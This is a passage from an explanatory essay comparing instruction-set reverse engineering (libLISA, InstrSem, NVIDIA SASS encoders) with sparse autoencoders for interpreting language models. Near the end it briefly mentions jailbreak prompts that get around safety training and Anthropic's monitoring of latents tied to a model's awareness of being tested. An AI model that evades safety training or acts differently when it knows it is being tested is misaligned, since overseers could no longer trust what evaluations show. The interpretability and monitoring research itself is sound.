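where n is how often the call code occurs, p is how many of those occurrences point to a valid address, and v is how many point to a place with the return code just before it. A perfect pair scores 1.

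In a 64-bit ARM build of the networking program OpenVPN, the real call instruction occurs about 1,600 times, but about 1,200 of those calls lead to functions with no return instruction immediately before them. If all the addresses are valid, the correct call-return pair should score (800 + 1,600) / 4,800 = 0.5. Its measured score was 0.478. An incorrect pair scored higher, at 0.612, because the method wrongly identified the padding before many functions as the return instruction.

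Results on other programs varied just as much. For OpenVPN on MIPS, an older fixed-length architecture, the right pair scored 0.866 and the runner-up 0.449. The method failed on a MIPS copy of the download tool cURL, which has only about 40 direct calls, but succeeded after the researchers recompiled cURL with settings that produce more. On x86-64, which has variable-length instructions, every leading candidate scored 0.001.

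These tests also used much information that an analyst of an unknown processor wouldn't have. Pettersen and Morrison looked up the instruction length, the lengths of the two codes and the position of the code in the file with ordinary tools and manuals, then supplied them. An analyst could recover some of this by trial and error, since the score peaked at the correct instruction length in all four programs where Pettersen and Morrison varied it.

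The analyst still can't tell from this what most instructions do. Two processors could run the same file even if one adds where the other subtracts, and the analyst can only judge each reading by whether the resulting program makes sense. The available clues come from compilers, as do those that disassemblers use to separate code from data.

### Running single instructions

An analyst who has the processor can test instructions on it instead of guessing. In *Breaking The x86 ISA*, Domas (2017) searched x86 chips for instructions without assuming anything about their format. He measured an instruction's length using page faults, the errors a processor raises when it tries to access unavailable memory. If the candidate bytes are at the end of accessible memory and the processor still tries to fetch another byte, the instruction must be longer. Domas compared the results with a disassembler's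 output and found many undocumented instructions, but an analyst still had to work out by hand what they did.

*libLISA* (Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) automated that part too. The tool puts an x86-64 processor into a chosen state, runs one instruction inside a virtual machine and records the new state. A state consists of 769 bytes of registers and flags, plus any memory the instruction accesses. The tool does this tens of millions of times for each instruction it analyses.

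libLISA works through the possible bit strings in order, starting from 00, and discards those that the processor rejects. It can't try them all, because a single instruction that loads a 64-bit constant into one of 16 registers has 2⁶⁸ forms. Instead, it analyses one form, works out which bits only select operands, and skips the other forms. Craaijo and colleagues call a set of bit strings that perform the same operation on different operands an encoding.

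libLISA flips each bit of the instruction in turn to find the operand bits. For each variant, it changes parts of the starting state and records which parts of the final state change as a result. This shows what the instruction reads and writes. The paper uses an imaginary processor with four-bit instructions and the registers AX, BX, CX and DX as an example.

| Instruction | Change from 0100 | What it does | Guess about the changed bit |
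|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | none | computes BX from AX | |
| 1100 | first bit | invalid | part of the operation code |
| 0000 | second bit | computes AX from AX | selects the destination |
| 0110 | third bit | computes BX from CX | selects the source |
| 0101 | fourth bit | computes BX from BX | selects the source |

The guesses suggest a single encoding in which the second bit selects the destination and the last two select the source. This may be wrong, because the guesses came from flipping one bit at a time, without checking the values. So libLISA searches for counterexamples. With 5 in CX, instruction 0110 puts 10 in BX, while 0010 puts 37 in AX. The results would be the same if the second bit only selected the destination, so it must also change the operation. libLISA therefore removes that bit from the operand fields and keeps the last two.

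On a real processor, the same procedure finds two operand fields in the second byte of the instruction 00 d8, which adds one 8-bit register to another. These fields lie within the reg and r/m fields described in AMD's manual, which libLISA does not use.

The remaining step is to find the formula that connects inputs to outputs. A search program proposes one that fits the examples so far, and a tester runs the instruction from up to two million random states, looking for a case where the formula fails. Any failure becomes a new example, and the search starts again. For the 8-bit addition, the search finds (x + y) mod 256 for the result and x + y > 255 for the carry flag, which records overflow. It builds formulas by filling in the blanks in 143 templates for numbers and 553 for conditions, which it can combine into if-then trees, and gives up after two attempts of seven and a half minutes.

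Uniformly random states can miss rare cases. For example, adding 1 to a 32-bit number produces a carry out of the top bit only when every bit is already 1, which happens once in 4.3 billion uniformly random numbers. libLISA therefore favours numbers with long runs of zeros or ones.

### What libLISA found and left out

Craaijo and colleagues ran libLISA on four chips: two AMD Ryzens (a 3900X and a 7700X), an Intel Xeon Silver 4110 and an Intel Core i9-13900. The i9 has two kinds of core, which they treated as separate machines, for a total of five. Each run took between 7 and 21 weeks and found about 118,000 encodings, with formulas for 89% to 90% of them. To check coverage, they extracted 3.19 million instructions from ordinary Linux programs. The encodings covered 99.99% of the instructions libLISA was designed to handle, and 97.36% of all the extracted instructions.

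Checking the formulas was harder, because there is no complete and trustworthy description of x86-64 to compare them with. The best available was a formal model of 3,155 instruction variants, which had taken other researchers eight months of work to extend by hand. About half of these variants could be compared with libLISA's formulas. Depending on the machine, 1,469 to 1,558 agreed and 21 to 32 disagreed. The handmade model was wrong in 18 to 28 of the disagreements, and libLISA in 3 to 7.

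The tool's own mistakes came from rare cases that the random tests had missed. For one instruction that sets a flag when a 256-bit register is all zeros, it concluded that the flag never changes, because it had never tried 256 zeros. Such mistakes were rare enough for Craaijo and colleagues to build an emulator on the formulas, with a few instructions written by hand. It ran six small jobs, such as listing a directory, and all 1.24 million instruction executions matched the real processor. (*Sem86* (2026), a later emulator of a whole PC, still uses handwritten formulas, and its makers plan to replace them with libLISA's.)

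libLISA recovers some behavior that the manuals don't document. The two AMD processors accept about 2,570 undocumented encodings, each of which duplicates a documented instruction except for one bit that the hardware apparently ignores. Manuals also leave some results undefined, and processors differ in those results. The researchers wrote a seven-instruction function that requests a service from the operating system for one input on the Ryzen 3900X but never does so on the Xeon.

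libLISA has substantial exclusions, though. It skips several prefixes that can precede almost any instruction, because including them would have made each run at least 84 times longer. It finds floating-point instructions but doesn't look for their formulas, and it leaves out instructions reserved for the operating system, as well as timing and interactions between cores. It observes only the 769 bytes and the touched memory, so an instruction that flushes a cache seems to do nothing. The researchers also used knowledge the tool lacked when they chose which state to record and wrote the templates, and they tuned one of the search settings by testing it on x86.

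*InstrSem* (Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) is less open to that last objection because it works on several architectures. It starts from one bit string, runs it from systematically varied states and searches for a compact formula for each part of the state that changed. It then finds the operand fields by altering the instruction's bits and matching the changes in behaviour to bit positions. Supporting a new architecture requires writing only a short description of it and a small program that runs single instructions.

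InstrSem recovered 136 instructions in 77 hours on LA64, the 64-bit instruction set of the Chinese chipmaker Loongson. Counting every combination of operands, these instructions account for about 1.01 billion of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings. InstrSem also discovered undocumented vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. It also handled part of x86-64 and a macro language from Logitech, a maker of mice and keyboards.

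InstrSem's accuracy is clearest on RISC-V, an open instruction set with a public specification. The paper's abstract reports correct results for more than 97.81% of the 64-bit base set. The *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which explains how to reproduce the work, reports 34 of 38 integer instructions, or 89%, so the higher figure presumably measures something else. Most of the appendix's experiments use QEMU, a software emulator, so the tool recovers the behavior QEMU's programmers wrote, which can differ from the chip's. InstrSem found instructions that behave differently on QEMU and Loongson's hardware.

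Recovering an undocumented instruction set takes someone with the hardware days to months of computing time, and for most instructions this work is needed only once. Afterwards, the analyst can decode and analyse binaries much as if there had been a manual. This difficulty does not closely resemble that of understanding neural networks, which counts against the simplest form of the thesis.

### Recovering NVIDIA's encodings

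NVIDIA GPUs are an intermediate case because the company discloses some information about their machine language, SASS. NVIDIA's manual *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) has a chapter on the instruction set, but the company has never published the bit patterns that encode the instructions. It supplies a disassembler that turns SASS bytes into text, but no official assembler to turn text back into bytes, which a researcher needs to modify a program.

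In *Decoding CUDA Binary* (2019), Hayes, Hua and colleagues flipped one bit of an instruction in a compiled program, then ran the disassembler again to see which part of its output had changed. They then searched for the bits that controlled each part.

Suppose the first operand of a multiply-and-add instruction is register 9 (R9). The number 9, or 1001 in binary, appears in three places in the 64-bit instruction: in up to 10 bits starting at bit 2, up to 5 bits starting at bit 19, and up to 4 bits starting at bit 59. In a second example, the operand is R5, and the number 5 appears only at bit 2, in a field of up to 8 bits. These two examples are enough to show that the register number occupies 8 bits starting at bit 2.

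Hayes and colleagues' program used such results to generate assemblers, which turn text back into machine code. The assemblers worked for four successive GPU generations, up to the Pascal chips of 2016, and reproduced every program that the researchers tried. The researchers automated the process because NVIDIA changes the encoding in almost every major generation.

Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, needs no flipped bits. His method relies on the encoding being very regular. Once the operation and its options are fixed, each bit of an operand flips a fixed set of bits in the instruction, so the encodings of different operands combine by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. In Gai's small example, the operand bits 1000 produce the code 10100101, and 0110 produces 11111001. Since 1000 ⊕ 0110 = 1110,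 the code for 1110 must be

10100101 ⊕ 11111001 = 01011100,

even though no program in the sample contains it. The operand 1001 is different. No example so far has had a 1 in the last position, so the method has no way to work out its code and refuses to produce one.

Gai used 3,225 compiled GPU files for training, then disassembled and reassembled each one. All 3.41 billion bytes of code came out identical. This shows that the encodings are regular, but it is weak evidence of coverage because these were the training files. He separately tested an encoder for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, on two libraries that were not in its training data. The encoder accepted 81.5% of the instructions in one and 85.4% in the other. It needed 1,504 more independent examples to cover every instruction in both.

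The disassembler is a useful oracle, but its output can omit information. For one Rubin instruction, it prints the same text whether bit 18 is 0 or 1, so Gai had to recover the bit's value from the original bytes.

These methods recover the link between bits and names, which is less than libLISA recovers. Gai's method would work equally well if NVIDIA's disassembler printed "subtract" for every addition. Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) had to assemble the instructions' meanings separately for NVLift, a tool that translates SASS into a processor-independent language. They combined the results of earlier reverse engineering and checked them by running code.

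NVIDIA's software also turned out to contain part of the missing manual. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) reports that the disassembler expands an internal description of the instruction set as it runs, and that a project called DocumentSASS captured the text. The text still takes work to interpret because it describes each field through tables and conditional rules meant for the disassembler. In *EoSS*, Avalos and Rogers extracted specifications from the same kind of embedded data, generated instructions from them and ran these on real GPUs. They validated between 443 and 1,239 classes of instruction for each of seven architectures. GPU researchers have thus benefited from a vocabulary that somebody had already written down, whereas a trained network contains no such file.

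### What timing adds

Microbenchmarks, tiny programs that repeat one operation many times, reveal how fast instructions run and which parts of the processor execute them. An instruction's latency is the time until its result is ready, and its throughput is the rate at which the processor can complete many of them. If 1,000 multiplications take 3,000 clock cycles when each needs the previous result, but only 1,000 cycles when they are independent, the latency is three cycles and the throughput is one multiplication per cycle. A researcher can find out which execution unit (a circuit for a particular kind of work) handles an instruction by running it alongside others that keep one unit busy. If everything slows down, they share that unit. The website uops.info publishes such measurements for Intel and AMD processors.

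Instruction timings don't identify the operation, since adding and subtracting typically take the same time. Measuring them also requires some prior knowledge of the instruction set, because nobody can build a chain of dependent instructions without knowing which registers each one reads and writes.

On NVIDIA's GPUs, a programmer also has to recover the timing of instructions. Since the Kepler generation of 2012, the compiler rather than the hardware has scheduled instructions, and the binary includes codes for how long to wait between them. In one sequence that Hayes and colleagues decoded, the GPU must wait at least 16 cycles after the first instruction and none after the second. Someone who knew every operation but not these codes could easily write a program that reads a register before its new value has arrived. Avalos and Rogers also measured timing across the GPU's execution units,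 including delays caused by competition for resources that programmers can't reach through NVIDIA's documented programming language.

### Would these methods work on a network?

Researchers who study networks have better access than any of these analysts. They can set the activations at any layer to any values, run the rest of the network, and read every number along the way. They can also run one layer or one neuron alone. Yet they still don't have a list of units, so libLISA's success must depend on more than the freedom to experiment.

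An undocumented instruction set can be recovered partly because an analyst can isolate an instruction without knowing what it means. The processor executes a string of bytes, and page faults show where the string ends. The analyst can also learn a lot by flipping single bits in the instruction. Craaijo and colleagues point out that each bit usually has one purpose, because designers can then wire it directly to the part of the chip it controls.

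The coordinates of a residual stream need not behave this way. In the idealised pentagon of five features in two dimensions, with feature 1 along the first coordinate, raising the second coordinate from 0 to 1 turns on features 2 and 3 together, with outputs of 0.69 and 0.26. To turn on feature 2 alone, the researcher would already have to know its direction. Neurons inside MLP blocks are better units to vary, and sometimes very good ones, as with the six neurons that prepare for a vowel after "an", but many neurons are polysemantic.

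Choosing the starting state raises a related problem for neural networks. An analyst can put any values in a processor's registers and still learn a fact about the instruction, because some program could have put the same values there. But many of the activation vectors a researcher could write into a network may never arise from any text. The network will still produce an output, though that output may reveal little about how the network handles language.

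A processor determines what each bit string does, but not how the bit strings should be grouped. libLISA's 118,000 encodings and the handmade model's 3,155 variants cover many of the same instructions, but neither grouping is simply a finer division of the other. Craaijo and colleagues consider it impossible to recover the manual's own categories from the hardware. This is harmless, because a correct model built on either grouping predicts the same result for every bit string.

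In a neural network, the counterpart of those predictions is the arithmetic, which researchers know from the start. They only have to find the grouping, and libLISA offers little guidance on that. The comparison therefore means the thesis has to be narrowed. A missing vocabulary is a modest obstacle when experiments can identify it, so it could explain why networks are hard to understand only if experiments can't identify the vocabulary of a network.

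Exact checking also matters. A formula for an instruction predicts every bit of the result, so a single mismatch is enough to reject it. A researcher can measure a network's activations just as precisely, but a label such as "plural noun" doesn't predict a number. A numerical approximation does, though it normally leaves some error, so the researcher has to decide how much to accept. libLISA's search also depended on knowing what to look for. Engineers know that instructions add, shift and compare, and 696 templates built from such operations were enough for nine tenths of the encodings. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might represent.

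The last advantage is that a recovered instruction set can be reused. Of libLISA's encodings, 95,170 behaved identically on all five machines, and Gai found that five varieties of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs share one encoding scheme for the instructions they have in common. Months of computing time are justified when the result applies to every program compiled for a processor. A list of features for Llama 3.1 8B would likewise apply to every prompt given to that model, but a researcher could not assume that it held for the next model, or even for a second training run of the same model from different random starting weights.

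## How is a vocabulary of features learned from a network's activations?

To learn a vocabulary of features, researchers record a network's activations on a large amount of text, then search for a dictionary of directions that lets them rebuild each recorded vector by adding up only a few of the directions. They assume that any one piece of text involves a small share of what the network can represent. A sentence about a lease has nothing to do with DNA or chess openings, so most features should be absent most of the time. Statisticians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. Olshausen and Field used the same idea in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

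### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has two halves. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z of numbers, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder turns z back into an approximate copy of x, written x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

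x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a row in W_enc and a column in W_dec. The row determines when the latent is active, through a dot product with x. The column is the direction that the decoder adds, and the latent's number in z is the amount to add. The two b's are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over the recorded activations.

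The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its copy. An SAE trained on this term alone could copy every vector perfectly and explain nothing, by using one latent for the positive half of each coordinate and another for the negative half. The second term penalizes latent activity. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the entries of z, which are never negative, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

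Researchers would rather limit the number of nonzero entries, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. They instead penalize the sum of the entries' absolute values, known as L1, which also shrinks the entries. If a latent should have strength 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 0.2, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, where z is the strength the SAE assigns. This loss is lowest at z = 0.9, so the SAE understates the latent's strength.

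Gao and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, used an older rule called TopK instead. It keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).

The loss is then just ‖x − x̂‖². This removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 directly, but every token gets k latents even when fewer would suffice. A variant called BatchTopK shares the total number of latents across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others.

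Training an SAE on a small model takes little compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, on 500 million tokens. Each dictionary took about twelve hours on one GPU. Training leaves the latents unlabeled. To label one, researchers usually collect passages where it is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.

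### Three directions in a plane

An encoder can output the wrong feature values even when the dictionary is exactly right. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along unit directions 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. A plain encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction, then applies ReLU.

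| Features present | Activation vector | Dot products | Encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoder is correct for a single feature. When two are present at full strength, each lowers the other's dot product by 0.5, so the encoder reports both at half strength. A weak feature can disappear beside a strong one, and all three at full strength cancel out. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls these errors feature shrinking and feature vanishing. It proves that, for directions like these, the errors become negligible as features become so rare that two almost never occur together.

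Different encoder weights would not solve the problem. Latent 1 should output 1 for feature 1 alone, for features 1 and 2, and for features 1 and 3. Only zero weights with an offset of 1 achieve this, but then the latent also outputs 1 for feature 2 alone. The activation vector for features 1 and 2 still determines which features are active, because d₁ + d₂ is the only combination of at most two directions, with positive strengths, that produces it. An encoder that works in several steps can find this combination by correcting its first estimate for the overlaps.

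*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tested a five-step encoder. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the error fell only from 0.179 to 0.148, so little of the error on that model comes from a weak encoder.

### When is the dictionary unique?

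An instruction set exists whether or not anyone recovers it, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary by optimisation, and a different dictionary might have done equally well. Sparse coding theory gives conditions under which no other dictionary could do as well.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data vector is y = Aa, where the columns of A are the true directions and a has at most k nonzero entries. Given suitable data, any dictionary that reconstructs every data vector exactly, using at most k columns for each, must equal A up to the order and scale of its columns. These ambiguities are unavoidable. For example, doubling a column and halving its entry in a leaves y unchanged.

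The case k = 2 shows why this works. All the vectors that combine features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that combine features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a single line along the direction of feature 1. With enough examples, any other dictionary that fits them must produce the same planes and therefore contain the same lines.

The theorem requires the directions to be distinct enough that two different k-sparse codes never produce the same vector. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) expresses this condition using the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of columns that can cancel out in a weighted sum. The spark must be greater than 2k. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. That is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as −d₃. An SAE doesn't allow negative strengths,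 but a fourth latent pointing along −d₃ would reconstruct d₁ + d₂ by itself at half the penalty.

| Condition for uniqueness | Status in language models |
|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed directions | assumed, and some researchers dispute it |
| At most k features are present at once | unknown; the researcher picks k |
| Spark is greater than 2k | unknown, and NP-hard to compute |
| The data cover enough combinations of features | unverified |
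| Reconstruction is exact | false |

Hillar and Sommer's simplest guarantee holds given k + 1 random examples of every combination of k features. With four features and k = 2, that is 18 examples. Nelson and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents with k = 40 on 512 million tokens, and for those sizes the formula gives about 10⁹⁸ examples. That many are sufficient but not necessary, and later theorems require less. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result for more features than dimensions, even when the number of features is unknown, but the result still assumes a limit on how many features are present in each example.

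Exact reconstruction is also not strictly necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) shows that small errors in the data lead to small errors in the dictionary, and that part of the guarantee still holds if the learned dictionary is larger than the true one. Nelson and colleagues replace the condition on every possible combination with one on the combinations that occur, which researchers can measure. Their guarantee loosens as the reconstruction error grows. They say it is poorly understood whether real SAE dictionaries are conditioned well enough for the codes to be unique.

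Even where a unique answer exists, training may not find it. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average. Such directions almost always satisfy the spark condition, because any 100 of them are independent. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity and scored them on explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average vector.

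When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Features in language vary enormously in frequency, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried frequencies that varied by a factor of about 20,000. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

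### What the reconstructions leave out

The method spread quickly after 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and an Anthropic team found latents in a one-layer model for things like DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 12 million of them were ever active. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million on GPT-4 and kept all but 7% of them active, partly by adding a loss term that gives inactive latents something to reconstruct.

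To see how much of a model's behaviour survives, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's copies and let the rest of the model run. They measure the damage by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *Aligned Training* (2026) states the usual score as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the model's normal cross-entropy, H* is the value with the SAE's copies, and H₀ is the value with the activations set to zero.

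This score makes SAEs look better than they are, because it compares them with setting a layer to zero, which wrecks the model. If the model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.2 scores 98%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But by the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

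Some of the damage is avoidable. In some models, early layers produce a few enormous activations that steer attention and put nearly all the variance along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that on tokens with such activations, SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct that direction. Removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards made inserting the SAE up to 44% less harmful to the model's predictions.

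The same direction can make an SAE's explained variance look high even when the SAE reconstructs everything else poorly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 1/890 of the variance lies outside that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model missed 33% of that variance but still explained 99.96% of the total, because the missed part was only 0.33/890, or about 0.04%. Across the models they tested, the SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside this direction. Their dictionaries were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on five million tokens, so larger ones may well do better. The problem barely affects some published dictionaries, such as OpenAI's for GPT-2, because their makers rescaled the activations first.

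Nobody knows exactly what the missing part contains. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fit better with a term for error that no number of latents would remove. This error could be noise or structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. Engels and colleagues, whose work Delisle and Tan cite, found that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the activations, so at least that much isn't random. Some of the error comes from training one dictionary on all kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose ones.

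### Readable labels from random networks

Nobody has the true list of features to compare against, so researchers have often treated readable latents as a sign of success. If a latent is active on legal documents and little else, it seems reasonable to think the network has a feature for legal text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on untrained networks.

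One study compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions of the same models with random weights. It also included a control in which each token's input vector was new random noise every time the token appeared. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote labels for 100 latents from each sparse autoencoder (SAE). The same model then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from a latent's label whether the marks showed where that latent was active.

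For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. The noise control scored close to chance. On most of the reconstruction measures, the trained and random networks were also closer to each other than either was to the control.

The readable labels in the control may come from structure already present in the inputs. In a random network, the word "lease" starts from the same vector each time, and random layers turn it into another vector characteristic of "lease". If the input is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which keeps the sparse code z but changes the directions. An SAE can find the direction for "lease", and a language model can label it accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about leases. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make their inputs look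 sparser than they were. They left open which effect matters more.

Two earlier studies did find a difference between trained and random networks. Anthropic's 2023 study found that label scores were higher for a trained one-layer model than for a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess data is different from text. Words are rare and meaningful by themselves, so a network that merely passes them along looks interpretable, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't present in the input in that way.

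They also don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They measured how many different tokens activated each latent and found that the trained models' latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while latents in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Training evidently changed the latents, but the label scores didn't reflect this.

Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse experiment, with a trained network and a partly random SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay within about 37° of its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on label quality and 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for ordinary SAEs. The constraint is less strict than it seems, since up to 36% of each direction's squared length can still be learned. But SAEs with completely fixed random directions also remained competitive.

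A label score measures whether a description of the text predicts when a latent is active. A latent could score well without affecting the network's later computation, and a quite different dictionary could score equally well. Similarly, disassembly can produce a readable instruction that never runs, such as the addition decoded from the bytes `01 e8` in the seven-byte program earlier.

An analyst can expose that mistake by running the program. The nearest equivalent for a latent is changing it and checking whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. Korznikov and colleagues included a test of this kind, which measures how well researchers can use latents to edit one fact about a subject without changing others. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72, so a good score on this benchmark isn't enough to validate a vocabulary either.

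### How laboratories use SAEs now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results. In one experiment, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether latents helped to detect harmful requests disguised by new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better than a probe limited to a few latents. The team also said it was unclear whether a network has a set of "true concepts" to find. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise found that simple baselines matched SAEs at tasks such as spotting spurious correlations, though they did not rule out other uses.

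Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the probing experiment was a poor test of the vocabulary. Even a perfect list of features might not improve classification, because a linear probe can combine any number of features. This seems right, and it means the experiment is better evidence of whether SAEs are useful than of whether they are correct. Marks still agreed with another participant that SAEs are closer to a clustering method than to a way of finding the directions a model uses.

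In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the DeepMind team's move from complete reverse engineering to work it can check against concrete safety tasks. DeepMind hasn't abandoned the tools, though, and later that month it released Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), a collection of SAEs and transcoders (which approximate a layer's computation rather than reconstruct its activations) for every layer of Gemma 3.

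Anthropic still uses SAEs in safety work. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes researchers searching transcripts of worrying behaviour for active latents, such as ones related to distress or to the model's awareness of being tested, and then using these latents to monitor other transcripts. The main complaint is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One experiment averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred the resulting description 77% of the time, but could pick out the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

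Another Anthropic method explains activations without a list of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) criticise SAEs for restricting every explanation to a fixed vocabulary that may have gaps. In their system, one language model describes an activation vector in ordinary English and a second rebuilds the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the original activations.

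Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When an early version answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data. The descriptions can also get details wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in the text.

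## Do two training runs learn the same features?

Two training runs learn some of the same features, but the overlap ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder (SAE), how long it trains and what counts as a match. A number called the seed determines the random weights each run starts from. If a network has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, a new seed should change only the order of the list. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct list, an advantage few other tests of an SAE's features have.

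### Matching two dictionaries

Latent 7 in one SAE has no particular connection with latent 7 in another, because shuffling the latents leaves an SAE's output unchanged. Researchers therefore have to match latents by their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

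The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but two latents can then end up with the same partner. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have these similarities with latents B1 and B2:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which gives 1.6, because pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives only 1.0.

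In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) run this algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both matchings pair it with the same feature and both similarities are at least 0.7, an angle of about 46° or less. This is a close match because random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. According to an earlier blog post by their research group, EleutherAI, they chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagree.

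The Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two SAEs with 131,000 latents each. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same fraction of shared features when they used nearest neighbours instead.

### What changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP block in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. (The blog post gave 53% for what seems to be the same experiment.) SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

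More runs recovered only some of the missing features. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents might have no counterpart however many runs are added.

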